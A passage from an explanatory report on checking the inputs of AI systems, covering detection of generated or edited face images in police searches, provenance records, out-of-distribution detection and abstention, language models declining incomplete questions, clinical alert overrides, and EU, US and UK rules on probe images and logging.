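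Even with original files, most alarms could be false. Suppose 1% of 25,000 monthly searches use a generated face. The DINOv3 detector would catch about 232 of those 250 faces but also flag about 1,213 real photographs, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. An operator would need some other way to check, such as asking where the picture came from. Examining the face more closely is unlikely to be enough. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that generated faces fool even people with exceptional face-recognition skills.

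A detector may also miss images from a new generator if they look unlike anything in its training data. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of DINOv3 trained only on satellite images, and it caught 12% of generated images in a test where the usual version caught 90%. The usual version was trained on web images, which probably included many generated ones.

Recent results are more encouraging. *RED* (2026) describes a detector tested on 18 generators, including several recent ones. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks generated pictures above real ones, was 98.0% on clean images, 96.5% after heavy compression and 92.4% after blurring. But a fixed threshold can fail even when the ranking is good, as the ink marks in the skin cancer test showed.

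Test collections can also mislead. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined one in which the real pictures were already compressed JPEG files and the generated ones were uncompressed. One detector seemed to improve when the researchers compressed all the pictures further, but about half of that apparent improvement disappeared when they first saved every picture in the same format. A police force that tests a detector on CCTV stills and freshly generated faces could make the same mistake.

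### Finding edited regions

Detectors of AI-generated images are much less useful when most of the picture is real. The DINOv3 detector caught only 45% to 61% of pictures in which an AI tool had changed one region. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unaltered part of the picture masks the signs of editing. A detector called Effort caught 77% to 80%, but in their tests on pictures from the web it also wrongly flagged 49% to 82% of real photographs. Its better result on edited pictures may partly reflect a tendency to flag pictures whether or not they are real.

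Other software tries to locate the edit by mapping how likely each pixel in a picture is to have been altered. Testers often score the map with F1, which combines the share of altered pixels that the software flagged with the share of flagged pixels that were altered. A perfect score is 100.

Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization*, tested image-manipulation detectors on more than 530,000 pictures from news outlets and everyday photography. One detector, MMFusion, scored 82.6 on news photographs with the kinds of edits it had trained on. It scored 51.5 on news photographs edited with unfamiliar tools, 56.7 on everyday photographs with familiar edits, and 22.8 on everyday photographs edited with unfamiliar tools. A police force would probably face both changes, since CCTV stills don't look like news photographs and detectives use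 whatever editing software they have.

The detectors were no better at catching clumsy edits than convincing ones. For one detector, the area under the curve was 80.9% for edits that people found unrealistic and 80.7% for edits they found realistic. A detector can miss a badly pasted mouth that an officer would notice at once. The detectors performed relatively well on unfamiliar edits to people, but these edits replaced a whole person or object, not just a chin or a pair of eyes.

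Compression weakens the detectors further. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) explains that recompressing, resizing and cropping can remove the fine traces that many of them rely on. In *OCBI* (2026), lowering the JPEG quality setting from 90 to 50 cut a detector's F1 score from 71 to 47 on one set of pictures. Some detectors lose much more accuracy than others. *From Passive Perception to Active Memory* (2025) reports that the best of six detectors saw its score fall from 70 to 68 after WhatsApp compressed the pictures and to 58 after WeChat did, while the weakest fell from 35 to 12 and 7 respectively. Taking a screenshot also saves the picture again, often at a different size, so it can hide an edit even if the operator didn't intend to.

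If the original file is available, software can find edits much more reliably by comparing the two versions. Nichols and colleagues did this to find changes outside the regions they had asked the editing tools to alter. For each pixel they calculated

D = ⅓ [(R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)²],

where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue in the original (1) and the edited picture (2). They treated any D above 0.0025 as a visible change. Police software would first have to allow for permitted changes such as cropping, rotation and brightness correction. A pasted chin would then stand out however realistic it looked.

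### Signed records of origin

A camera or editing program can also record a picture's history as it happens. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for such records. A C2PA record can include which device or program made the picture, when, and what each later program changed. It also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone alters the picture, the same calculation gives a different code. The camera or program then signs the record digitally with a secret key.

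To check the record, software recalculates the hash and verifies the signature. It finds a valid record, an invalid one or none. Forging a signature without the key is practically impossible, so the check's usefulness depends mainly on how many incoming pictures still have a record. A police force could count them and would probably find few. Many cameras don't create these records, and they are lost when someone takes a screenshot or sends the picture through an app that strips attached data, so a missing record isn't evidence of editing.

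A valid record can also mislead. If someone uses a camera that signs its images to photograph a screen showing an edited face, the record will correctly list the camera as the source. The signature shows where the file came from but does not prove that the scene was real.

### Why a lookalike passes every image check

The photograph of Woody Harrelson that New York detectives searched with would probably pass all of these checks, even though it shows someone other than the man in the store. A publicity portrait is a sharp image of a real person facing the camera, and it might even have a valid C2PA record.

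Better image analysis cannot solve this, because the same file would be a proper probe image if Harrelson were suspected of a crime. A check that examines only the file has to give the same answer whether or not he is the suspect. ISO/IEC's quality standard covers only software that "inspects exactly one image", and detectors of edits and generated faces have the same limit.

Software could compare the portrait with the still from the store, but detectives use a lookalike because the still is too poor to match. A web search for copies of the picture would identify a famous actor, but not a stranger whose photograph came from an old case file. To catch the substitution reliably, the system needs a record of where the picture came from and why the operator thinks it shows the person sought.

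### A submission form

The system could ask for this information before each search:

| Question for the operator | What the system does with the answer |
|---|---|
| What is this picture: a camera image from the incident, another photograph of the person sought, a drawing or composite, a generated image, or a photograph of someone else? | Allows an ordinary search only for the first two |
| How do you know that it shows the person sought? | Shows the answer to whoever reviews the candidates |
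| Which item of evidence is the original file? | Copies the file from the evidence system and stores its hash |
| What did anyone change, and with which program? | Compares the two files and flags any change the operator didn't list |

The form would work best against practices that operators consider legitimate. New York detectives described their edits openly in training material, so they might well have answered truthfully that a photograph showed someone other than the suspect. The system could then have stopped the search or labelled every candidate as a match to a lookalike.

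A hurried operator may pick the first answer on the list or upload a screenshot as the original. Leaving every answer blank at the start would help with the first problem, and copying the file directly from the evidence system would help with the second. An honest operator can also be wrong, such as by taking a profile picture from the social media account of someone else with the suspect's name. The reviewer can at least see from the answer to the second question how weak the connection between the picture and the suspect is.

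A dishonest operator could save the actor's portrait in the evidence system as a doorbell image, or photograph an edited picture on a screen and submit the result as the original. The form can't prevent this, but it records the false statement with a name and time, and a supervisor can compare that statement with the footage. If supervisors checked a random 5% of submissions and recognized every false one they saw, an operator who lied 20 times would have a 64% chance of being caught.

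## Reading the model's own signals and declining to answer

A submission form depends on what the operator writes in it, but software can also look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. An unfamiliar input may produce an embedding far from those of the validated inputs, even if the final answer looks normal. Out-of-distribution detection methods use such signs to flag inputs unlike a model's training or test data. The system can then warn the operator or decline to answer, which researchers call abstention.

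### Why a meaningless input can get a confident answer

A classifier gives each possible class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. A skin cancer classifier with two classes, melanoma and harmless mole, can't answer "neither". If someone submits a photograph of a coffee stain, the classifier still divides the 100% between the two classes, and the split can be far from even.

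Confidence can even grow as an input moves away from the training data. Suppose a sepsis formula adds 0.5 to the logit for each degree of body temperature above 37°C, which works well enough for real patients. If someone entered a normal Fahrenheit reading of 98.6, the formula would add 30.8 and the predicted risk would be practically 100%. A range check would catch this error, but there are no such simple limits for the thousands of pixels in a photograph.

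### Three scores for unfamiliar inputs

Let z₁ to z_K be the logits for K classes. The simplest detector uses the highest class probability,

P(x) = max_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and flags the input x if P is low. It can't catch the coffee stain if the classifier is confident that the stain is a melanoma.

The energy score uses the same logits but keeps information that the probabilities discard:

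E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j).

Logits of 10 and 5 give the first class a probability of 99.3%. So do logits of 1 and −4, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. But the first pair has an energy of about −10, and the second about −1. If familiar inputs usually have energies near −10, the second input is suspicious despite its high class probability.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input's embedding, h, lies from the training data:

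D(x)² = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ).

Here μ is the average training embedding, and C is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers in the embeddings vary and how they vary together. The formula gives more weight to deviations in numbers that vary little. If one number typically varies by 1 and another, independent one by 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to D² for the first and 0.25 for the second.

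Face search has no fixed list of classes, so the first two formulas don't apply directly. The best candidate's similarity score serves much the same purpose as the highest class probability, so a match threshold is a simple out-of-distribution detector. The Mahalanobis distance works with face embeddings, but developers train face models to ignore lighting, pose and other differences between pictures of the same person. An embedding that ignores these may also contain little information about whether the picture is a photograph or a drawing.

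### Subtle and gross departures

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared many detectors of unfamiliar pictures on a network that recognizes 1,000 kinds of objects and animals. Some unfamiliar pictures closely resembled the familiar ones, while others, such as close-ups of surface textures, were very different. The table shows the approximate area under the curve, which is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar picture as more unusual than a random familiar one.

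| Detector | Subtle departures | Gross departures |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 76% | 85% |
| Energy | 76% | 89% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55% | 74% |
| ASH, which removes weak internal signals before computing the energy | 78% | 96% |

ASH was much better than the simplest method at catching gross departures but hardly better at catching subtle ones. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an area under the ROC curve of 96% catches about 56% of unfamiliar pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of familiar ones. At 76%, it catches only about 9%. Many of the departures in police work are probably subtle, since a photograph with a pasted chin still looks like a photograph of a face.

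Better engineering can't remove this problem entirely. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that if unfamiliar inputs can take any form, no method that learns from familiar inputs alone is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector. The difficulty is that a detector with few false alarms has to accept nearly everything that resembles a proper input, which may include some improper inputs. Woody Harrelson's portrait is one of these, because it is a clear photograph of a face.

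Fang and colleagues also identified narrower conditions under which learning is possible. A police force might therefore build a good detector for pencil sketches from example sketches, but it shouldn't expect one detector to catch every kind of improper input.

### A test with a known false-alarm rate

The formulas don't determine how unusual an input must be to trigger a warning. A conformal test sets the limit by comparing the new input with a reference set from the validated conditions. The software computes the same score for all of them, counts the k reference inputs that are at least as unusual as the new one, and calculates

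p = (k + 1) / (n + 1),

where n is the size of the reference set. With 999 validated inputs, if 4 are at least as unusual as the new one, p = (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. This is below 0.01, so the test flags the input at the 1% level.

The test will wrongly flag a proper input at most 1% of the time. If the new input comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any place when the software ranks all 1,000 from most to least unusual, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. This is true of any score, even a useless one, so the 1% limit doesn't show how many improper inputs the test will catch.

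The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely, so the newest input is no more likely than the others to be unusual. A new camera or a change in the patients a hospital treats can break this assumption. The reference inputs must also be separate from the model's training data, because the training data may score as more familiar than new inputs do. They must be proper inputs too. If a police force fills its reference set with past searches that include many sketches, the test will treat sketches as normal.

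The 1% limit is also an average. If one group supplies 5% of the proper inputs, 20% of that group's inputs could be flagged and none of anyone else's, and the overall rate would still be 1%. A hospital could prevent this by keeping a separate reference set for each group. Each set would need at least 99 inputs, because the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1).

### How many flags are correct

A flag's usefulness also depends on how common improper inputs are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of improper inputs and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 inputs.

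| | 500 improper inputs | 50 improper inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 400 | 40 |
| False flags | 95 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 81% | 29% |
| Improper inputs missed | 100 | 10 |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but most of its flags in the second column are false. Operators who see mostly false flags may start to dismiss them all. On the bell-curve assumption, a stricter limit that falsely flags only 0.1% of proper inputs would reduce the false flags in the second column to about 10, but the detector would catch only about 27 of the 50 improper inputs.

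A detection rate of 80% is also optimistic. If the detector's scores for proper and improper inputs follow bell curves, that rate requires an area under the ROC curve of almost 99%. Even with 500 improper inputs, a detector that catches 9% of subtle departures would produce 45 correct flags and 95 false ones.

### Answering fewer cases with fewer errors

Selective prediction means answering only when an answer seems reliable enough. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures that researchers use to describe it. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A low selective risk means little unless coverage is also known, because a system can achieve it by answering only the easiest cases.

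The following invented example applies the same detector to 1,000 inputs, 100 of them improper. The model is wrong on 1% of proper inputs and 60% of improper ones, and it declines to answer whenever the detector flags an input.

| Proper inputs wrongly flagged | Coverage | Selective risk | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (detector off) | 100% | 6.9% | 931 | 69 |
| 1% | 91.1% | 2.3% | 890 | 21 |
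| 10% | 81.3% | 1.2% | 803 | 10 |

Turning the detector on avoids 48 wrong answers but loses 41 correct ones. Loosening the limit to 10% avoids 11 more wrong answers but loses 87 more correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about eight times as much harm as a correct one does good. As with rejected retinal photographs, the best setting also depends on what happens to the cases the system declines.

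### Judging whether the person is in the gallery

In many face searches, the most useful warning would be that the person sought is probably not in the gallery. A system with a match threshold can give this warning by returning no candidates, but the threshold is unreliable when image quality varies.

*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses the ranks of the top candidate's other photographs to estimate whether that candidate is the right person. For a true match, the other photographs should also rank near the top, for example 2nd, 3rd and 5th. If a stranger ranks first because of a similar beard, expression or lighting, the stranger's other photographs may lack the resemblance and rank far down the list, perhaps 40th, 310th and 2,200th.

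To train a classifier on this pattern, the researchers searched for each person twice, once with four of the person's older photographs in the gallery and once with none. The classifier, a small neural network, received only the ranks of the top candidate's three other photographs. The table shows how often it correctly judged whether the person was in the gallery, for Black men and the face model AdaFace. Guessing would be right half the time.

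| Probe image | Ranks of other photographs | Score threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97.7% | 71.4% |
| Blurred | 97.4% | 72.5% |
| Reduced to 28 by 28 pixels | 93.3% | 71.6% |
| Distorted by simulated air turbulence | 97.5% | 71.6% |

The method was also about 95% accurate on real pictures of people in sunglasses. With the older model FaceNet, however, it did no better than guessing on the low-resolution pictures.

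The comparison makes thresholds look worse than they are, because Bhatta and colleagues set theirs at a strict level based on one false positive in 10,000 searches. When members of the same research group later tested clear photographs from the same collection, again with AdaFace, a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error was right about 99.8% of the time. Another alternative, combining the candidate's photographs before scoring them, reached 93.5% on low-resolution pictures, slightly more than the new method.

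There are also practical obstacles. The method needs at least two photographs of the top candidate, and the tests used four. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each type of image damage and each demographic group, so the software would have to know which one to use, even for a CCTV still that may be blurred, small and badly lit at once.

The later study, *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026), presents a method that needs only one photograph per person. It runs the search with ten versions of AdaFace that differ only in their random starting weights. If all ten rank the same person first, the method classifies the person sought as in the gallery. Otherwise it classifies them as absent, on the theory that different versions will usually pick different lookalikes. The table shows its accuracy with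 a gallery of 12,926 people and two photographs of each.

| Probe image | Agreement among ten versions | Threshold set on clear photographs | Threshold reset for each image type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Reduced to 18 by 18 pixels | 90.4% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| Reduced to 14 by 14 pixels | 65.7% | 50.4% | 64.8% |

On clear photographs, agreement is less accurate than a threshold, but agreement needs no adjustment for poor ones. Resetting the threshold for each image type works about as well, but it requires knowing in advance how scores behave for that type.

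The two methods also make different errors on the worst pictures. Agreement recognized only 33% of the people who were in the gallery but rejected 98% of those who were not. The reset threshold got about 65% right in each group. The threshold set on clear photographs rejected almost everyone.

Pangelinan and colleagues report that when agreement correctly indicated that someone was in the gallery, the top candidate was the right person 97% to 100% of the time. This figure excludes searches for people who were not in the gallery. In 6% of those searches, all ten versions agreed on the same wrong person, even with clear photographs. If only 15% of a police force's searches were for people in the gallery, about a quarter of unanimous results from clear photographs would be wrong, compared with about 1% of results accepted using the threshold. Galleries of millions could produce more unanimous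 errors because they are more likely to contain a very close lookalike.

Neither study tested sketches, composites or edited photographs. All the probe images were real photographs of the person sought, some of lower quality. The agreement method may be especially vulnerable to edits, because all ten versions receive the same pasted chin and were trained on the same data.

Neither method can detect that a photograph shows a lookalike rather than the suspect. If detectives search with Harrelson's portrait and he is not in the gallery, a good membership test will detect that and may stop the search, which is the right result. But if they use a photograph of a lookalike from an old case, that person probably has a custody photograph in the gallery. The test would then correctly report a match, and the detectives would have a confident identification of the wrong person.

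### How often language models guess

Language models can also decline to answer, and some do so far more than others. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, with no penalty for declining. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

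In early November 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's models guessed much more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The OpenAI figures are not exactly comparable with Google's because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy in October.

A model that answers more questions correctly can also give more wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in early November, at 68%, and its net score implies that it answered another 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's scores imply about 59% correct and 5% wrong. Of the questions each model answered fully, Claude got about 24% wrong and Gemini 7%. Gemini is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good, which is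 surely true of most medical questions.

These questions include all the facts needed to answer them. Patients' messages to chatbots often leave out a needed fact, and the chatbot should then ask for it.

### Whether models decline when facts are missing

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with no definite answer, including many with missing information. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The models almost never declined to answer on medical cases that lacked key facts about the patient. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were based on.

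Those models are now old, but a similar weakness appeared in later tests. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that several leading models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of incomplete questions. The researchers also examined the written reasoning of two open models, which often mentioned that something was missing but answered anyway. To address this, they tried instructing models to check for missing information first. They also tried training models to state whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it was not.

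| Model and remedy | Mentioned the missing information | Declined to answer | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, none | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, instruction | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, training | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3, none | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3, instruction | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3, training | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

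After the training, each model correctly answered four or five fewer of every 100 complete questions. If avoiding an unsupported answer is worth as much as giving a correct one, the training is a net benefit once more than about 7% of questions are incomplete. For Qwen3, the instruction alone produced most of the improvement, and a hospital could add such an instruction to a chatbot without retraining the model.

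A model's internal signals may also reflect the problem when its answer doesn't mention it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal signals distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones even when the models fail to decline the unsolvable ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses such signals to trigger a clarifying question during a conversation. It performed nearly as well as a system that was told which messages were incomplete. The method works only if the operator can access the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell models over the internet generally don't provide.

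The wording of an answer is a poor substitute for the model's own signals. Sadi and colleagues gave five open models 142 factual questions in complete and incomplete versions. For example, they changed "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" to "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined in 33.7% of the incomplete cases. When they answered, their error rate rose from 39.1% on complete questions to 52.0% on incomplete ones. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no expression of doubt such as "I think" or "might".

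Sadi and colleagues used the lowest available reasoning settings and told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged some of them from asking questions. Even so, a user shouldn't treat a firm tone as evidence, because only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

### Knowing what to ask and when to stop

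Noticing that a fact is missing is easier than working out which fact it is. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models logic problems with a known number of missing facts and asked how many were missing. The models answered "none" less than 1% of the time. This is much better than Gu and colleagues found, probably in part because the question prompted the models to look for gaps.

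But the models often underestimated how many facts were missing. When two facts were missing, their guesses were too low more than four times as often as too high. When they had to select the missing facts, no model chose exactly the right set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% with three. In conversations, they often stopped asking questions before they had enough information to determine the answer.

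Most models gathered enough information almost as often when they followed an irrelevant first question with a useful one as when they started well. This suggests that a chatbot should check whether it has enough information after every reply, not just once at the start.

Huang and colleagues also tested models on diagnostic pathways from clinical guidelines and textbooks, where one finding determines what to ask next. With pelvic pain, for instance, the next examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Asking in the wrong order reduced accuracy even when the model eventually obtained every fact it needed. Another language model, which had been given the facts, answered the questions, so the tests don't show how well they would work with a frightened patient.

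## Rules, records and how operators respond to warnings

Flagging an improper input helps only if the operator acts on the warning. Most of the evidence on this comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses. Doctors dismiss most of these alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

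If police dismissed image warnings as often, a detector that caught 80% of improper inputs would stop only about 16% of them.

However, many overrides are reasonable. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that only 7.3% of 382 reviewed alerts for 20 drugs were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure for all alerts is probably higher. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found that reviewers considered 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

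Acceptance can be just as misleading. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended blood pressure drugs for people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it more than half the time, often because they wanted to repeat the measurement first. When they accepted the alert's pre-filled order, they signed it only about a third of the time.

### Requiring a click, a reason or a phone call

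Two trials in Philadelphia tested stronger warnings about warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous to combine with some other drugs. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) studied orders that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Some clinicians saw an ordinary alert, and others saw one that required a response. Clinicians dropped the order after 28% of the ordinary alerts and 25% of those requiring a response, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

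The other trial concerned warfarin and an antibiotic. It used a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order but left clinicians a way around it. Penn Medicine, the university health system involved, reports that clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had delays in getting a drug they needed, though none came to harm.

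There were 194 of these alerts, so the block prevented about 85 more drug combinations than normal practice would have, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether the block was worthwhile depends on how dangerous the combinations and the delays were. For a patient with a severe infection, a late antibiotic could be worse than the drug interaction.

Asking for a written reason is less drastic. A trial in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles tested ways to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar illnesses that antibiotics don't help. All the clinicians received some education, and some practices used more than one of the other methods. The table shows the share of visits for these illnesses that ended in an antibiotic prescription.

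| Method | At the start | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Education only | 24.1% | 13.1% |
| Software suggests other treatments | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| Clinician writes a justification in the patient's record | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| Emails compare clinicians with the best performers | 19.9% | 3.7% |

After adjustment for earlier trends and overlapping methods, written justifications lowered prescribing by 7.0 percentage points more than education alone did, and the emails lowered it by 5.2 points more. The effect of suggesting other treatments could have been due to chance. A year after the trial ended, only the clinicians who had received the emails were still doing significantly better than the control group, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*.

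Written reasons may have worked, where a required response failed, because colleagues can read them later. But the trials involved different drugs and settings, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Overriding an alert takes more effort still when it requires a phone call. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hard stop on repeat laboratory tests. Doctors could override the stop only by calling the laboratory, which they did after 3% of the alerts. The hospital avoided about $184,000 in costs over two years, a figure that excludes the time doctors spent on the calls.

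A police force could block all edited probe images, but this would also stop an examiner from covering wounds in a photograph of an unidentified dead person. That search may be worth running, because DNA or dental records can then confirm or reject the match. A block might also lead officers to submit a lookalike's photograph as the suspect's, or to ask another force to run the search.

A better design might require a written reason and a call to a supervisor for edited images. It might block only searches with a known lookalike. Nobody seems to have tested such designs in police face search.

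### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, the organization that uses it. The deployer is usually the police force or hospital that employs the operator. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include police face search and many medical devices that use AI.

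Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must give the intended purpose, the accuracy the system achieved in testing, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also specify the input data. For a face search, the instructions might give a minimum distance between the eyes and warn that nobody has tested the system on sketches.

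Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions and, under Article 26(4), to ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A police force chooses its own probe images, so this second duty would fall on the force. A portrait of Woody Harrelson has little relevance to identifying someone else. The rule is less clear about a blurred photograph of the right person, because "representative" describes a collection of data better than a single picture.

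Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an organization becomes legally responsible as a provider when it repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use. Under Article 25, a hospital that set up a general-purpose chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first would take on a provider's duties, including testing the chatbot's accuracy for that purpose.

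A detective who submits a sketch to an ordinary face search probably doesn't trigger Article 25, because the system was already high-risk and the sketch doesn't change it. If the instructions rule out sketches, the police force would be breaching Article 26 instead.

None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. In *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, Mills (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the main deadline for listed high-risk uses, such as police face search, to 2 December 2027 but left the obligations unchanged. The deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is now August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and argues that the amendment mainly bought time.

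### American and British rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic software, according to the use their maker intends. The maker has to support its claims for that use, and the authorization may specify conditions. The original authorization for the retinal system IDx-DR specified the camera. But doctors may legally use an authorized device in other ways, so the rules restrict what a company can claim more than what a clinic does.

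US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations themselves. In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance relaxing its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The guidance also advises developers to tell clinicians what data the software needs and when values are missing or unexpected. Hospitals can adopt exempt software without FDA review of its accuracy.

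In September 2025 the FDA also asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices after hospitals adopt them, including how to detect changes in their inputs.

Britain has no law specifically about police face recognition. UK Parliament POST, which briefs members of Parliament on science and technology, describes the current rules as a mixture of common law, general legislation, codes of practice and police policies. The College of Policing provides procedural guidance, and a government consultation on a new legal framework closed in February 2026.

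The Forensic Science Regulator, a British public official, has a statutory code that requires forensic units to validate their methods, but only for the activities the code defines. POST's account of the rules on face recognition does not mention the code, which suggests that it is not currently an important check on these searches. In December 2025 the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to review the use of face recognition with the regulator's help. POST's overview, which covers events up to March 2026, includes no findings from that review.

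### What written policies let officers submit

Little law specifically covers the choice of probe image, so it depends largely on local policy. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2026) governs searches that the center's analysts run for police inside and outside the state. Analysts may edit a picture after they have searched with the original. The policy attaches a June 2025 guide from the face identification group FISWG for details.

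That guide describes a series of increasingly intrusive edits. Analysts start by cropping the picture, then may rotate or resize it, turn the face toward the camera, and adjust sharpness or colour. The last stage includes mirroring half the face and creating missing features. The guide warns that such edits may introduce "external elements" and lets each agency decide whether to allow them.

New York's 2026 policy rules out these last edits. Indiana's policy does not say whether its analysts may make them, and it has no rule on sketches or composites, which the attached guide places "beyond the scope" of its advice. In Britain, the published account of West Yorkshire Police's searches is unclear about whether detectives may search with e-fits.

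Indiana is stricter about what happens after the search. A second analyst should review any likely candidate, and the first analyst then checks the person's background against the known facts of the case before passing on the lead. If the analyst finds no likely candidate, the officer who requested the search doesn't receive the rejected pictures, so the officer can't pick someone from them.

The FISWG guide also recommends more editing and another search if no potential candidate appears, which increases the risk of a false lead. Suppose the person sought is not in the gallery and each search has a 10% chance of producing a convincing stranger. Five independent searches would then have a 41% chance of producing at least one. Searches with versions of the same picture are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but probably still well above 10%. If the file contained only the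 last search, a reviewer would not know about the four failed searches before it.

### What a useful log holds

Indiana requires analysts to save each edited picture separately and record what they changed and when. The system logs who ran each search, and the center must run random audits at least once a year. A FISWG checklist attached to the policy also recommends recording the image's source, the database, and the software's version and configuration. The checklist does not include whether the lead was correct, so an auditor could establish that an analyst followed the procedure without learning whether the search found the right person.

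A log designed to measure accuracy would include the following:

| What to record | What the agency could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Original file, its source and whom it shows | How accuracy differs between kinds of input |
| Every edit and every search, including those that returned nobody | How many attempts came before a lead |
| Software version, gallery and match threshold | Whether a change of settings affected accuracy |
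| Each warning and the operator's reason for overriding it | Whether the warnings predict errors |
| Candidates shown and each reviewer's decision | Whether the software or a reviewer made the mistake |
| Eventual outcome and the evidence for it | How often leads were correct |

The software has to save the original input before a warning leads the operator to change it. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a hospital trial in which the record system did not keep a doctor's first order if the doctor corrected it after an alert. The researchers had to redesign how orders were recorded to find out what the alert had changed. A face search system should likewise keep a rejected picture when the operator replaces it.

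The AI Act's minimum requirements for logs would not be enough to measure accuracy. For face identification, Article 12 requires a record of when each search took place, which database it used and who verified the results, but it requires the input only for searches that led to a match. Without the other inputs, an agency can't check whether the software missed someone. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, but many criminal cases take longer to resolve.

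Privacy rules can also remove evidence of errors. Indiana's policy requires the center to purge people from the system once it learns they are confirmed innocent. This protects them, but the center would need to keep an anonymous record of each wrong match to count its mistakes.

### Measuring accuracy in use

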